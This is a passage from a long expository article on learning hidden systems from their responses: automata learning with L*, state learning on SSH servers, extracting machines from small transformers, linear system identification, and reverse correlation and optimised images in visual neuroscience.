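The learner treats two sequences of presses as leading to different states only after the same further presses have produced different responses after each. Its model therefore never has more states than the smallest machine that produces the hidden behaviour. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the model, so the learner needs no more equivalence questions than the smallest machine has states. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the total running time as polynomial in the size of the smallest machine and the length of the counterexamples.

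Much of this efficiency comes from choosing the stimuli. Finding the smallest machine that fits a given record of responses is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A learner could also succeed in principle with equivalence questions alone, by proposing every possible machine in order of size, but it might have to try an enormous number before reaching the right one.

Membership questions give a lower limit on the number of states, but by Moore's theorem, no number of them can show that a sealed box has no more states than that. Only a teacher can confirm this, by answering an equivalence question.

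Mascherbauer and Aichernig separated the two parts of the guarantee when they proved L* correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. If the teacher's counterexamples are genuine, the learner always stops, and its result never has more states than the smallest version of the hidden machine. If the teacher also never confirms a wrong guess, the result is that smallest version.

### Replacing the teacher

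In practice, someone has to answer the equivalence question by testing the box. One way to do this is the *W-method*, which Tsun Chow published in 1978. Its test sequences will expose any wrong guess as long as the box has no more than a stated number of states. Allowing for one more state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs.

Random testing takes less work. Mascherbauer and Aichernig tried each guess on 500 random sequences of ten presses. For the even-number box, the tests produced the counterexamples (b, b) and (b, a, b), and the learner finished with the correct four states. Passing the tests could not prove the last guess right, but the researchers already knew that the box had four states, which completed the proof.

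The learner would do worse on a box that works like a combination lock, where the lamp stays dark unless the first ten presses match one particular sequence. There are 1,024 sequences of ten presses on two buttons, so 500 random sequences would all miss the right one about 61 percent of the time. The learner would then conclude that the box has a single state and never lights up.

Statistics can at least limit how often a wrong guess fails. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) replaces the teacher's answer to the i-th equivalence question with

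(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

random tests. The chance of ever accepting a machine that is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs is then at most δ. If a guess is wrong that often, n random tests all miss the error with probability at most e^(−εn), which for this number of tests is δ/2ⁱ, and these chances add up to no more than δ however many guesses the learner makes. With ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the first guess needs 369 tests and the tenth 993.

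The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A learner that missed the combination lock would satisfy it easily, since it would be wrong on only one sequence in 1,024. This may be good enough for summarising ordinary behaviour, but it is little help in finding security holes.

### Secure Shell servers

Security researchers use automata learning to check software that talks over a network. In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) applied it to servers for Secure Shell (SSH), the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. An earlier attack slipped optional messages into the opening exchange, in which the two computers agree on encryption keys. Vendors responded with a stricter mode, in which a server must end the connection if it receives an optional message during this exchange.

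A server that follows this rule has a simple state machine. The expected messages lead along a single line of states, and any other message closes the connection. To test real servers, Bäumer and colleagues built a program that could send 94 kinds of message, legal or not, at any point in the exchange. It also replaced each response with a simple label, because the random numbers in real responses would otherwise make every run look like a new state.

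The level of detail in these labels determines which states the learner finds. Bäumer and colleagues explain that an experimenter who could watch the processor and its registers would distinguish exponentially many states, while one who sees only replies over the network gets a much smaller machine that is more informative about the protocol's logic.

They learned 33 state machines from ten implementations. Seven of the ten broke the rule, and two had critical flaws. In Tectia SSH, an attacker who had an account on the server and could intercept the connection could log a victim into the attacker's own account and then capture what the victim typed. In the SSH server of Erlang's Open Telecom Platform, anyone who could reach the server over the network could run code on it without logging in.

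The researchers answered the equivalence question with their own targeted tests and random sequences, because a general-purpose method took too long. The violations they found can still be checked, since each is a particular sequence of messages that anyone can send again. The good result for the other three implementations is less certain, because they may have faults that none of the tests reached.

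### Trained neural networks

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied a version of L* to small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained each network to predict a known machine's state after each symbol it read in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Training sequences had 32 symbols and test sequences had 100.

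Membership questions are easy here, since anyone can give the network a sequence and read its prediction. To answer equivalence questions, Adriaensen and Maene divided the possible values of the network's internal activations, taken just before the output, into regions and treated each region as a state. They then searched for sequences on which this rough machine, the learner's guess and the network disagreed. The method therefore requires access to the network's internal activations, and its answers are still uncertain because the regions only approximate the network.

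They tried seven machines, training three networks on each. For six of the machines, the learner recovered the machine exactly in 17 of 18 runs, usually in a fraction of a second. The exception was a network that had not learned its task well.

The seventh machine, called Parity, has only two states and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. The networks predicted its state correctly only on sequences shorter than those in training. Over the last ten symbols of the long test sequences, they were right 46 percent of the time, which is about chance. The extracted machines agreed with the networks' predictions there only 50 percent of the time. L* assumes that the box follows some finite-state rule, and these networks apparently did not follow a simple one. Other researchers have proved that a transformer can represent Parity, so the failure came from what the networks learned from the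 data.

The extracted machines also revealed a flaw in how some earlier studies scored networks. Those studies trained networks only on valid sequences and counted a sequence as correct if the network accepted every symbol in it. Adriaensen and Maene found that networks trained this way did not learn the state that a machine enters after an invalid sequence, and that a network could get a perfect score on this measure after learning the wrong rule.

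## Linear systems driven by impulses and noise

Unlike Moore's machines, which jump between separate states, many systems in engineering change gradually, such as a room that warms up or a motor that gains speed. *System identification* is the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of such systems from records of their inputs and outputs. As with Moore's machines, the engineer needs a candidate class, most commonly the linear, time-invariant systems.

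A system is *linear* if, starting from rest, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone. It is *time-invariant* if the same input an hour later produces the same response an hour later. The staircase lamp is not linear, because flipping either switch turns it on, but flipping both leaves it off. Ashby's wheel and his electrical circuit are both linear and time-invariant. An engineer can check these properties by doubling an input or repeating it later. Most real systems have them only within limits, such as a motor's top speed.

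### From one impulse to every input

Suppose a small room has a unit that can heat or cool it. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the air outside. Every hour the room loses half of this difference, and the unit adds u degrees, with u negative when it cools:

x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

The output y is the thermometer reading, which is simply x. Call this system A.

An *impulse* is an input of 1 at a single moment and 0 at all others. The *impulse response* h(k) is the output k steps after the impulse, in a system that was at rest beforehand. For the room, h(0) is 0, h(1) is 1, and the response halves every hour after that.

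These numbers are enough to predict the response to any other input:

1. Any input is a series of impulses of different sizes, one at each moment.
2. By time-invariance, an impulse at time s produces the output h(t − s) at time t.
3. By linearity, an impulse of size u(s) produces u(s) times as much, and the outputs of all the impulses add up.

The result is the *convolution formula*:

y(t) = h(0)u(t) + h(1)u(t − 1) + h(2)u(t − 2) + …

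For example, if the unit adds 2 degrees in hour 0 and 4 degrees in hour 1, the formula gives these readings:

| Hour | From the first input | From the second input | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The engineer Rudolf Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, pointed out that the formula covers only systems that start at rest. If the room began 8 degrees warmer than the outside air, the readings after one, two and three hours would be 4, 2 and 1 degrees higher than the formula predicts.

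Moore's theorem still applies in a weaker form. If the engineer records the output for ten hours, he cannot rule out an echo in the eleventh, so like Moore's experimenter, he needs a limit on the size of the system. If a linear system has at most n state variables, the values from h(0) to h(2n) determine all the later ones. The room has one state variable, so three readings are enough if the thermometer is exact.

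### Noise instead of an impulse

An impulse strong enough to stand out from measurement errors may also damage the system or push it out of its linear range. Engineers can get the same information from a long, weak random input. The best-known such input is *white noise*, a random signal whose values at different moments are uncorrelated. Suppose it has mean 0 and variance σ².

To find h(k), multiply each output by the input from k steps earlier, and average the products over a long record. By the convolution formula, each product is

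y(t)u(t − k) = h(0)u(t)u(t − k) + h(1)u(t − 1)u(t − k) + h(2)u(t − 2)u(t − k) + …

In every term but one, the two inputs come from different moments, so their product averages 0. The exception is the term with h(k), which contains u(t − k) multiplied by itself, and this averages σ². Therefore

average of y(t)u(t − k) = σ² × h(k)

and dividing by σ² gives the impulse response.

A system with a short memory shows this exactly. Let y(t) = 3u(t) + 2u(t − 1), and choose each input by tossing a coin, +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so that σ² = 1. Four combinations of the last two inputs are equally likely:

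| u(t) | u(t − 1) | y(t) | y(t) × u(t) | y(t) × u(t − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| | | **Average** | **3** | **2** |

The averages are h(0) and h(1). Measurement errors cancel out too, as long as they have nothing to do with the input.

In a record of limited length, the unwanted terms do not cancel completely. If the unit in the room heats or cools by 1 degree at random for 1,000 hours, the estimates will typically be off by up to about 0.04, even with a perfect thermometer. The true h(6) is 0.031, which is too small to detect reliably with errors of that size. Four times as much data halves the error. Engineers can also fit all the values of h at once by least squares, which accounts for chance correlations in the input. Neuroscientists apply the same kind of averaging to nerve cells and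 call it spike-triggered averaging.

### Inputs that reveal too little

White noise is a good test signal because it keeps changing in ways that its past does not determine. A steady or regular input can leave very different systems looking the same. Compare the room with two rivals:

- System C keeps 75 percent of its extra warmth each hour, and its unit is half as strong: x(t + 1) = 0.75x(t) + 0.5u(t), with output x.
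- System D has no state beyond its last input: y(t) = −0.4u(t) + 0.8u(t − 1).

The table gives each system's output for three inputs. The first two columns show the output after the system has settled. The tone is a single-frequency input that repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0.

| System | Constant input of 1 | Tone | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.4, 0.8, 0.4, −0.8 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … |
| C | 2 | −0.24, 0.32, 0.24, −0.32 | 0, 0.5, 0.38, 0.28, … |
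| D | 0.4 | −0.4, 0.8, 0.4, −0.8 | −0.4, 0.8, 0, 0, … |

The constant input cannot separate A from C, and the tone cannot separate A from D, however long the engineer records. Once the transients have died out, a constant input gives only one number, the sum of all the values of h. A tone gives two, the tone's change in size and its delay. Those two numbers would be enough for someone who already knew that the system was a room with one unknown cooling rate and one unknown heating strength, but D is not that kind of system.

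Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* if it varies enough to avoid this problem. *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda, 2024) defines the property using a matrix whose columns are the runs of n successive inputs. The input is persistently exciting of order n if the rows of this matrix are linearly independent, which means that no fixed weighted sum of n successive inputs is always zero. A constant input fails at order 2, because u(t) − u(t − 1) is always 0. The tone fails at order 3, because u(t) + u(t − 2) is always 0.

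The required order depends on the candidate class. Suppose the system has at most N state variables, and its *lag*, roughly the number of successive outputs needed to work out its state, is at most L. Jan Willems and colleagues proved that if the data contain no noise, an input of order N + L + 1 is enough to determine the behaviour of a system with no hidden parts. For the room, N and L are both 1, so the order is 3. The input 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 has this order, so the engineer needs only five readings, even without knowing the starting temperature.

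This condition is sufficient, but it often requires more data than necessary. Camlibel and colleagues found a procedure that chooses each input after seeing the previous outputs and always finishes in the fewest possible steps. In one example, with 80 inputs, 10 outputs and 100 state variables, it needs 5,850 samples, while persistent excitation needs at least 20,330. Most of the benefit comes from knowing when to stop. Almost any random inputs would work equally well over the same number of steps, but the engineer can't calculate that number beforehand because it depends on the unknown system.

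### Parts that never reach the output

No choice of input helps with some parts of a system. Suppose the unit in the room also warms a sealed cellar, which keeps 90 percent of its extra warmth each hour. The cellar has no thermometer and does not affect the room. System B consists of both:

x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

z(t + 1) = 0.9z(t) + u(t)

The output is still x. An impulse in hour 0 produces the following:

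| Hour | System A: thermometer | System B: thermometer | System B: cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.729 |

The impulse responses are identical, so by the convolution formula the two systems respond identically to every input. After four hours the cellar is still almost three quarters of a degree warmer than before, but the thermometer does not register the difference.

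A part of the system can also affect the output without responding to the input. Suppose the walls still hold heat from yesterday's sun, which adds w to the thermometer reading, making it x + w. This w falls by a tenth every hour, whatever the unit does. If w starts at 5, it adds 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on to the hourly readings. If w starts at 0, it stays at 0, and no input will reveal that this part exists.

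Kalman called a part of a linear system *controllable* if inputs can drive it and *observable* if it affects the outputs. He proved that any linear system divides into four parts, one for each combination of the two properties. The impulse response determines only the part that is both controllable and observable. That part has the fewest state variables of any system with the same impulse response.

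The responses determine even this part only up to a change of coordinates. If an engineer measures the room's warmth in Fahrenheit degrees, x′ = 1.8x, the equations become x′(t + 1) = 0.5x′(t) + 1.8u(t) and y = x′/1.8. The numbers in the model change, but every output stays the same. If the model had two state variables, the engineer could replace them with their average and their difference. Such changes are symmetries, like the renaming of Moore's states, and neural networks also have symmetries among their weights. The rate of cooling, 0.5, is the same in all coordinates, so the responses identify it.

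Kalman noticed the similarity to Moore's theorem about the smallest machine, and wrote that the two were evidently "concerned with the same abstract facts". His term "controllable" corresponds to Moore's "strongly connected".

One of his examples is an electrical network with a coil, a capacitor and resistors. If the designer matches the coil to the capacitor and the network starts at rest, the current is always proportional to the voltage. Someone measuring at the terminals would conclude that the network is a single resistor. The coil and the capacitor respond to the voltage, but their effects on the current cancel.

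A hidden part can cause trouble later if it is unstable. If the 0.9 in the cellar's equation were 1.1, an impulse of 1 would have grown to about 107 after 50 hours while the thermometer showed almost nothing. Kalman described the same danger in analog computers, which represent each variable by a voltage. If the circuit contains an unstable hidden part, electrical noise makes its voltage grow, and the computer works normally until that voltage goes beyond its linear range. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, Gilbert (1963) attributed a series of mistaken stability analyses to engineers treating the *transfer function*, a form of the impulse response convenient for calculation, as a complete description of the system.

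An engineer can put a thermometer in the cellar, and this new output makes z observable in Kalman's terms. The probe on the inner wire of a logic circuit is the same remedy.

### The true circuit of a simulated fish

So far the engineer has known every input. Researchers often record the activity of many brain cells without knowing everything that drives them. In the room example, if the unit adds 1 degree every hour, the room settles at 2 degrees above the outside temperature. An observer who has the correct rule but assumes that the input is 0 will predict readings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Someone who predicts no change will be right every time. If the first observer picks models by their prediction errors, he will reject the correct rule.

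*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) demonstrated this with a computer simulation of a young zebrafish. Real young zebrafish turn and swim with the movement of the scene around them. The simulation included a body, eyes, water and a neural circuit based on research into real fish. The researchers moved stripes past the eyes in four different ways and recorded 36 units of this nonlinear circuit every millisecond, which gave them 400,000 samples.

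The task was to predict the activity of all 36 units over the next 256 milliseconds. Without the visual input, the circuit's true equations did worse than assuming that activity would stay the same, because the circuit settles to rest without a stimulus. With the visual input, their error fell to the limit of numerical precision. A model without the input can predict well only by attributing the steadiness of the stimulus to the circuit.

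Supplying the input was still not enough. Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write and revise programs that predicted the activity. They trained the programs on three of the four stripe patterns and tested whether they generalised to the fourth. They ran a second search with extra information, including a table of which early visual units connect to which later ones, but not the strength or sign of the connections. The table below compares the best-scoring program from each search. The activity of each unit ranges from 0 to 1.

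| Error | Without the wiring | With the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predictions, new pattern | 0.140 | 0.0003 |
| Strengths of connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Impulse responses, fish at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Impulse responses, fish swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Both programs predicted the familiar patterns almost perfectly. The first largely missed the connections from the early visual units to the later ones and relied on links among the later units that do not exist in the circuit. The second recovered the signs of the real connections and their relative strengths.

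The error of 0.140 is partly bad luck. Among the 50 best programs from the first search, the median error on the new pattern was 0.008, though this was still almost 30 times the median for the second search. The typical program's error in the connections was about as large as the best program's.

The simulation let the researchers run checks that nobody can run in a living fish. They had the true equations, so they could test whether those equations would rank first. They could also switch off the visual input without changing anything else, and stimulate one unit at a time in the simulated circuit and in each program to compare the impulse responses. With recordings from a living fish, they could have ranked the programs only by their predictions, and the first program would have looked excellent on familiar patterns.

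A wiring diagram of a real brain might help less than this result suggests. The second search was also given which groups of units depend on their own past, and that swimming changes how the early ones update, and a wiring diagram does not directly supply all of this. The recordings were also complete and precise, whereas recordings from real fish are noisy and miss many of the signals that drive the cells.

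### Choosing the next input

Lueckmann and colleagues fixed their four patterns beforehand. An experimenter who can stimulate cells directly may do better by using each response to choose the next stimulus. White noise is a sensible start when the experimenter knows nothing about the system, because it spreads its power evenly, but much of that power may reveal little. In *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, Ito and Proutiere (2026) analysed a method that makes a first estimate of the system with evenly spread noise, then reshapes the noise to drive the parts that are hardest to measure. They proved that, when high accuracy is required, no method using zero-mean random inputs can reduce the amount of data needed by more than a constant factor compared with theirs.

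*Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (Müller, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on simulated groups of 100 neurons. Each group's activity followed linear rules with only three slowly changing variables. In the hardest case, each variable fed the next in a chain, so a small push at the start grew before it died away. Brain circuits can amplify signals this way.

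The most successful method in that case re-estimated the system after every stimulation, then picked one of three stimulation patterns, each aimed at one of the system's three slow modes of decay. It used the three patterns equally often. It needed an average of 19 stimulations to estimate the rules for the three variables as accurately as random stimulation did after 1,000. Two earlier methods needed 116 and 313.

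The best method depended on what the researchers wanted to know. To estimate the full table of connections among the 100 neurons to a set accuracy, the new method needed 193 stimulations, while one of the earlier methods needed only 74, because the new method puts little effort into measuring anything outside the three variables. The figure of 19 also comes from favourable conditions. Müller and colleagues could record every neuron in the simulation, and they scored the estimates using the true relation between the neurons and the three variables, which they would also have to estimate in a real experiment.

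## A visual neuron shown random patterns

Random input also works on nerve cells, although they are not linear. A nerve cell in the visual system responds with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses of roughly equal size, so a recording mostly shows when the cell fired. The cell's *receptive field* is the region of the visual field where light changes the cell's firing. Around 1940 Keffer Hartline mapped receptive fields by flashing spots of light onto frogs' retinas, and in 1953 Stephen Kuffler found that in cats, light near the edge of a field has the opposite effect to light at its centre. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then moved spots and bars of light in front of cats while recording from the *primary visual cortex* (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many cells there responded best to a bar or an edge at a particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel called a cell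 *simple* if the bar also had to be in the right place, and *complex* if it could be anywhere in the field.

Experimenters who test a neuron with spots and bars can only find features they think to try, and the receptive field they map depends on the spot they use. A spot 100 times brighter may make the mapped field ten times as large (Ringach and Shapley, 2004, *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*).

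### Averaging the patterns before a spike

In *reverse correlation*, the experimenter shows the cell a rapid series of random patterns, like the snow on an untuned television, and keeps the ones that came just before a spike. Their mean is the *spike-triggered average*:

A = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Here N is the number of spikes, and sₙ is the pattern before the nth spike, a list of pixel brightnesses with 0 as average brightness. A pixel that does not affect the cell is bright before some spikes and dark before others, so it averages about 0. A pixel that excites the cell when bright averages more than 0.

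This is the same calculation that engineers use with white noise, except that it works backward in time from each spike, which is why it is called "reverse". Moments without a spike contribute nothing. When Erich Sutter applied it to a cell in a cat's visual cortex in 1975, he recorded the patterns and the spikes on two tapes and played them back a few milliseconds apart. Each spike triggered a camera that exposed the same piece of film, so the patterns added up on the film.

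Nobody can measure a cell's response to every pattern. If a movie has 8 pixels that are each black or white, there are 2⁴⁸ possible sequences of six frames, and showing them all at 100 frames a second would take about 90,000 years. Investigators therefore need a candidate class. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, describe the usual one, the *linear-nonlinear-Poisson model*, which has three steps:

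1. The cell multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is the cell's *filter*.
2. A fixed curve turns this sum into a firing rate. The curve can have any shape, so the cell can have a threshold or a maximum rate.
3. Spikes occur at random at that rate, whatever the cell did before.

If a cell works this way, the average recovers its filter, apart from the overall scale, under two conditions. First, the random patterns must be *spherically symmetric*, meaning that two patterns are equally likely whenever their squared brightnesses have the same sum. Drawing every pixel independently from the same bell curve ensures this. Second, the fixed curve must make the average pattern before a spike different from the average of all the patterns.

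Any pattern is the sum of a part that lies along the filter and a remainder that doesn't affect the filter's output. Under the first condition, reversing the remainder gives a second pattern that is equally likely to appear and equally likely to cause a spike. When the two patterns are averaged, the remainders cancel and only the part along the filter is left.

Once the experimenter has the filter, they find the curve by dividing the number of spikes at each value of the filter's output by the number of patterns that gave that value. Simoncelli and colleagues recovered both the filter and the curve of a simulated cell from 20,000 patterns and 950 spikes.

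### Three pixels

In a simple example, a screen shows three pixels, each either bright (+1) or dark (−1), with all eight patterns equally likely. One cell fires when pixels 1 and 2 are both bright, and a second fires whenever they match.

| Pattern | "Both bright" cell | "Matching" cell |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | fires | fires |
| +1, +1, −1 | fires | fires |
| +1, −1, +1 | | |
| +1, −1, −1 | | |
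| −1, +1, +1 | | |
| −1, +1, −1 | | |
| −1, −1, +1 | | fires |
| −1, −1, −1 | | fires |
| **Average before a spike** | **(1, 1, 0)** | **(0, 0, 0)** |

The average for the first cell correctly shows that pixels 1 and 2 matter and pixel 3 does not. Pixels 1 and 2 also completely determine when the second cell fires, but its average is the same as that of a cell that ignores the screen, because its bright pairs and dark pairs cancel.

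Even the first result does not identify the cell's filter. A cell that adds pixels 1 and 2 and fires when the sum exceeds 1 gives the average (1, 1, 0). A cell that counts pixel 1 twice and fires when the sum exceeds 2 gives the same average, because its sum exceeds 2 only when both pixels are bright. The patterns are not spherically symmetric, so the average need not point along the filter. With pixels drawn from a bell curve, the second cell's average would point along (2, 1, 0). Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) demonstrated this kind of bias with simulated cells in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, and noted that no amount of data removes it.

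### Features that the average misses

The matching cell leaves a trace in how the pixels vary together. *Spike-triggered covariance* measures this for every pair of pixels i and j:

Cᵢⱼ = [sum over all spikes of (sᵢ − Aᵢ)(sⱼ − Aⱼ)] / (N − 1)

For the matching cell, the products of pixels 1 and 2 are always 1 before a spike, so C₁₂ is about 1. Over all patterns the figure is 0. The experimenter then searches for weighted sums of pixels that vary more, or less, before spikes than they do in general. A computer finds them as the eigenvectors of the table C, and the corresponding eigenvalues are the variances. With three pixels it is easy to work out the variances by hand:

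| Combination | All patterns | Before the matching cell's spikes | Before the both-bright cell's spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 + pixel 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pixel 1 − pixel 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method detects a pattern that the average does not show. Before the matching cell fires, the sum of pixels 1 and 2 is always far from zero and their difference is always zero, while pixel 3 varies as usual.

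But black and white pixels cause a problem here too. The matching cell might fire because the sum of the two pixels is large in either direction, or it might fire constantly unless their difference is large. These are different filters, but both cells would respond identically to all eight patterns. Setting both pixels to average grey distinguishes them, because the first cell would be silent and the second would fire.

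The last column wrongly suggests that the difference between the two pixels matters to the both-bright cell. If the cell simply adds the pixels and compares the sum with a threshold, it has only one filter. The difference seems to matter because a sum of 2 forces the pixels to be equal. With bell-curve pixels, the variance of the difference would stay at 2. Covariance therefore requires the patterns to follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to many pixels), a stricter condition than the average requires. When Schwartz and colleagues showed black and white patterns to a simulated cell with two suppressive filters, the analysis found four. They report that similar false filters have turned up in real experiments.

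Complex cells are the real counterpart of the matching cell. In the standard model, a complex cell squares the outputs of two filters and adds them, so a pattern and its negative excite it equally. Schwartz and colleagues simulated such a cell with 50,000 patterns and 4,298 spikes. The average showed no structure, but two of the eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned the plane containing the two filters. Other researchers have found similar pairs of filters in cats and monkeys.

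The method needs many spikes, because the error in a filter shrinks only with the square root of the number of spikes per pixel. In one set of V1 experiments, Nicole Rust and colleagues needed at least 100 spikes for each stimulus dimension, or each pixel in each frame. A movie of 16 by 16 pixels in which the last ten frames matter has 2,560 dimensions, so it would require 256,000 spikes, or more than three and a half hours of recording from a cell that fires 20 times a second.

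### What random patterns revealed

For simple cells, reverse correlation largely confirmed what Hubel and Wiesel had seen. In 1987 Judson Jones and Larry Palmer flashed small bars at random places in front of cats and averaged the positions of the bars shown 50 milliseconds before each spike. The resulting maps had long, parallel bright and dark zones. Ringach and Shapley describe how R. Clay Reid and Shapley used coloured patterns to study cells in the monkey lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1. Each pattern affected only one of the three types of cone, the eye's colour receptors. The small cells of this relay were excited by one type of cone and suppressed by another, which no experiment with white light could have shown.

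Many cortical cells respond weakly to random pixels, because a clear edge rarely appears by chance. Ringach and his colleagues therefore drew patterns at random from a smaller set of gratings at various angles, and could map a cell's receptive field in 10 to 15 minutes. They also used the method to follow how a cell's preference for an angle develops, by counting how often each angle had appeared at each delay before a spike. They included a blank screen in the series to tell excitation from suppression.

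Across 242 cells in monkey V1, the preference for particular angles rose and faded within about 50 milliseconds. At first, the cells on average responded more to every angle than to the blank screen. Responses to non-preferred angles then dropped sharply, while the response to the preferred angle kept growing slightly. Ringach and Shapley inferred that inhibition from other cells sharpens the preference.

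When other researchers compared models with an earlier version of these data, a feedforward model, in which signals only travel onward from the eye, could not reproduce the data's main features. This was evidence against one proposed circuit, but it did not show which of the many circuits with inhibition is the real one.

The filters are weaker evidence about a cell's parts. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell that adds up the squared positive outputs of four filters, each tuned to a different angle. The spike-triggered average had a centre and a surround but no preferred angle. The covariance filters did not match the originals either, because the method forces them to be orthogonal. The recovered filters span the same space as the originals, so a model built from them can give the same responses, as can models built from many other sets of filters. This is a symmetry like the change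 of coordinates in a linear system. Spiking also departs from the model's third step, because a cell that has just fired needs a moment before it can fire again. This pause makes the analysis produce suppressive filters that the cell does not have.

### Natural images and their correlated pixels

Photographs drive cells in higher visual areas better than random pixels do and are closer to what the visual system normally handles. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, which makes neighbouring pixels in the average more similar too.

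Suppose a cell fires whenever pixel 1 is bright and ignores pixel 2, but the two pixels match 90 percent of the time. Their correlation is then 0.8, and the spike-triggered average is (1, 0.8). Pixel 2 seems to matter almost as much as pixel 1. Dayan and Abbott (2000), in *Neural Encoding II*, give the remedy for a linear model. In terms of pixels, the average is the table of correlations multiplied by the filter, so the experimenter multiplies the average by the inverse of the table:

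- The table is 1, 0.8 in the first row and 0.8, 1 in the second.
- Its inverse is the table 1, −0.8 and −0.8, 1, divided by 0.36.
- Multiplied by (1, 0.8), the inverse gives (1, 0), which is correct.

In real photographs, fine detail varies much less than broad patches of light and dark, so the correction has to magnify the fine detail in the average, including its noise. Photographs also contain edges and other structure that correlations do not describe, and these can produce false filters even after the correction. Schwartz and colleagues advise experimenters to show the same cell Gaussian patterns as a check.

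Another approach is to keep the photographs and replace the simple model with a flexible one that can learn whatever rule fits.

### Searching for the best image

In 2019 two teams did this with artificial neural networks and then tested the networks' predictions in animals. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, worked with five mice:

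1. They showed each mouse 5,000 photographs, for half a second each, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 cells in V1. The cells contained a substance that glows when they are active.
2. Overnight, they trained a network to predict every cell's response to a photograph. Its predictions reached 78 percent of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed.
3. For 150 cells per mouse, they began with a random image and repeatedly changed it in whichever direction most increased the network's predicted response. The end result was the cell's *most exciting input*.
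4. In the following days they showed these images to the same cells, mixed with others of equal contrast.

In textbook models, a V1 cell responds most strongly to a *Gabor patch*, a few blurred stripes that fade out at the edges. Many of the computed images instead contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, and the real cells mostly responded to them more strongly than to the alternatives.

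| Most exciting input compared with | Cells tested | Stronger response to it | Clearly stronger | Clearly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cell's linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| The best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| The best patch from 5,000 new photographs | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The whole photograph around that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

"Clearly" here means a statistically significant difference for that cell. The test is strong because the network had not been trained on images like these and could easily have found patterns that excited it but not the real cell. The team had chosen cells with reliable responses that the network already predicted reasonably well, so the figures may overstate how well the method works. The result comes from mice, and the best images for monkey V1 may be different.

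Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, studied V4, an area further along the monkey visual pathway. They used the internal activity of a network trained to label photographs to predict the response at each recording site. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reanalyses the recordings, reports that they came from three macaques, which had also seen 640 grey-scale pictures of objects against natural backgrounds. The synthetic images drove the chosen sites to higher activity than natural images did. Some were designed to raise one site's activity while keeping the others quiet, a harder goal that the team only partly achieved. A member of the team told MIT News that such a model is useful whether or not anyone understands how it works.

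An experimenter can also use a cell's responses to guide the search directly, without fitting a model to the cell. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a 2026 study of macaques, a computer generated a batch of images, showed each for a tenth of a second, and used one cell's firing rate for each image to create the next batch. This avoids errors in a fitted model, but each search finds images for only one cell, while a network trained once can supply images for thousands.

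### More than one best image

A single best image is an incomplete summary of a cell, just as a single average was. The matching cell responds equally well to two bright pixels and two dark pixels. The change that increases its response also depends on the starting image. If pixel 1 is bright, brightening pixel 2 makes the cell fire, but if pixel 1 is dark, brightening pixel 2 silences it. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* found this dependence in some real retinal cells, where the small change that most increased the response varied from one photograph to another.

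Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, searched for the full range of images that strongly excite a cell. For each cell, they computed 20 images that were as different from each other as possible, but that the network predicted would each produce at least 85 percent of the cell's maximum response. They then showed the images to eight mice and tested 500 cells. On average, the cells' response was 75 percent of their response to the most exciting input, somewhat below the predicted minimum of 85 percent.

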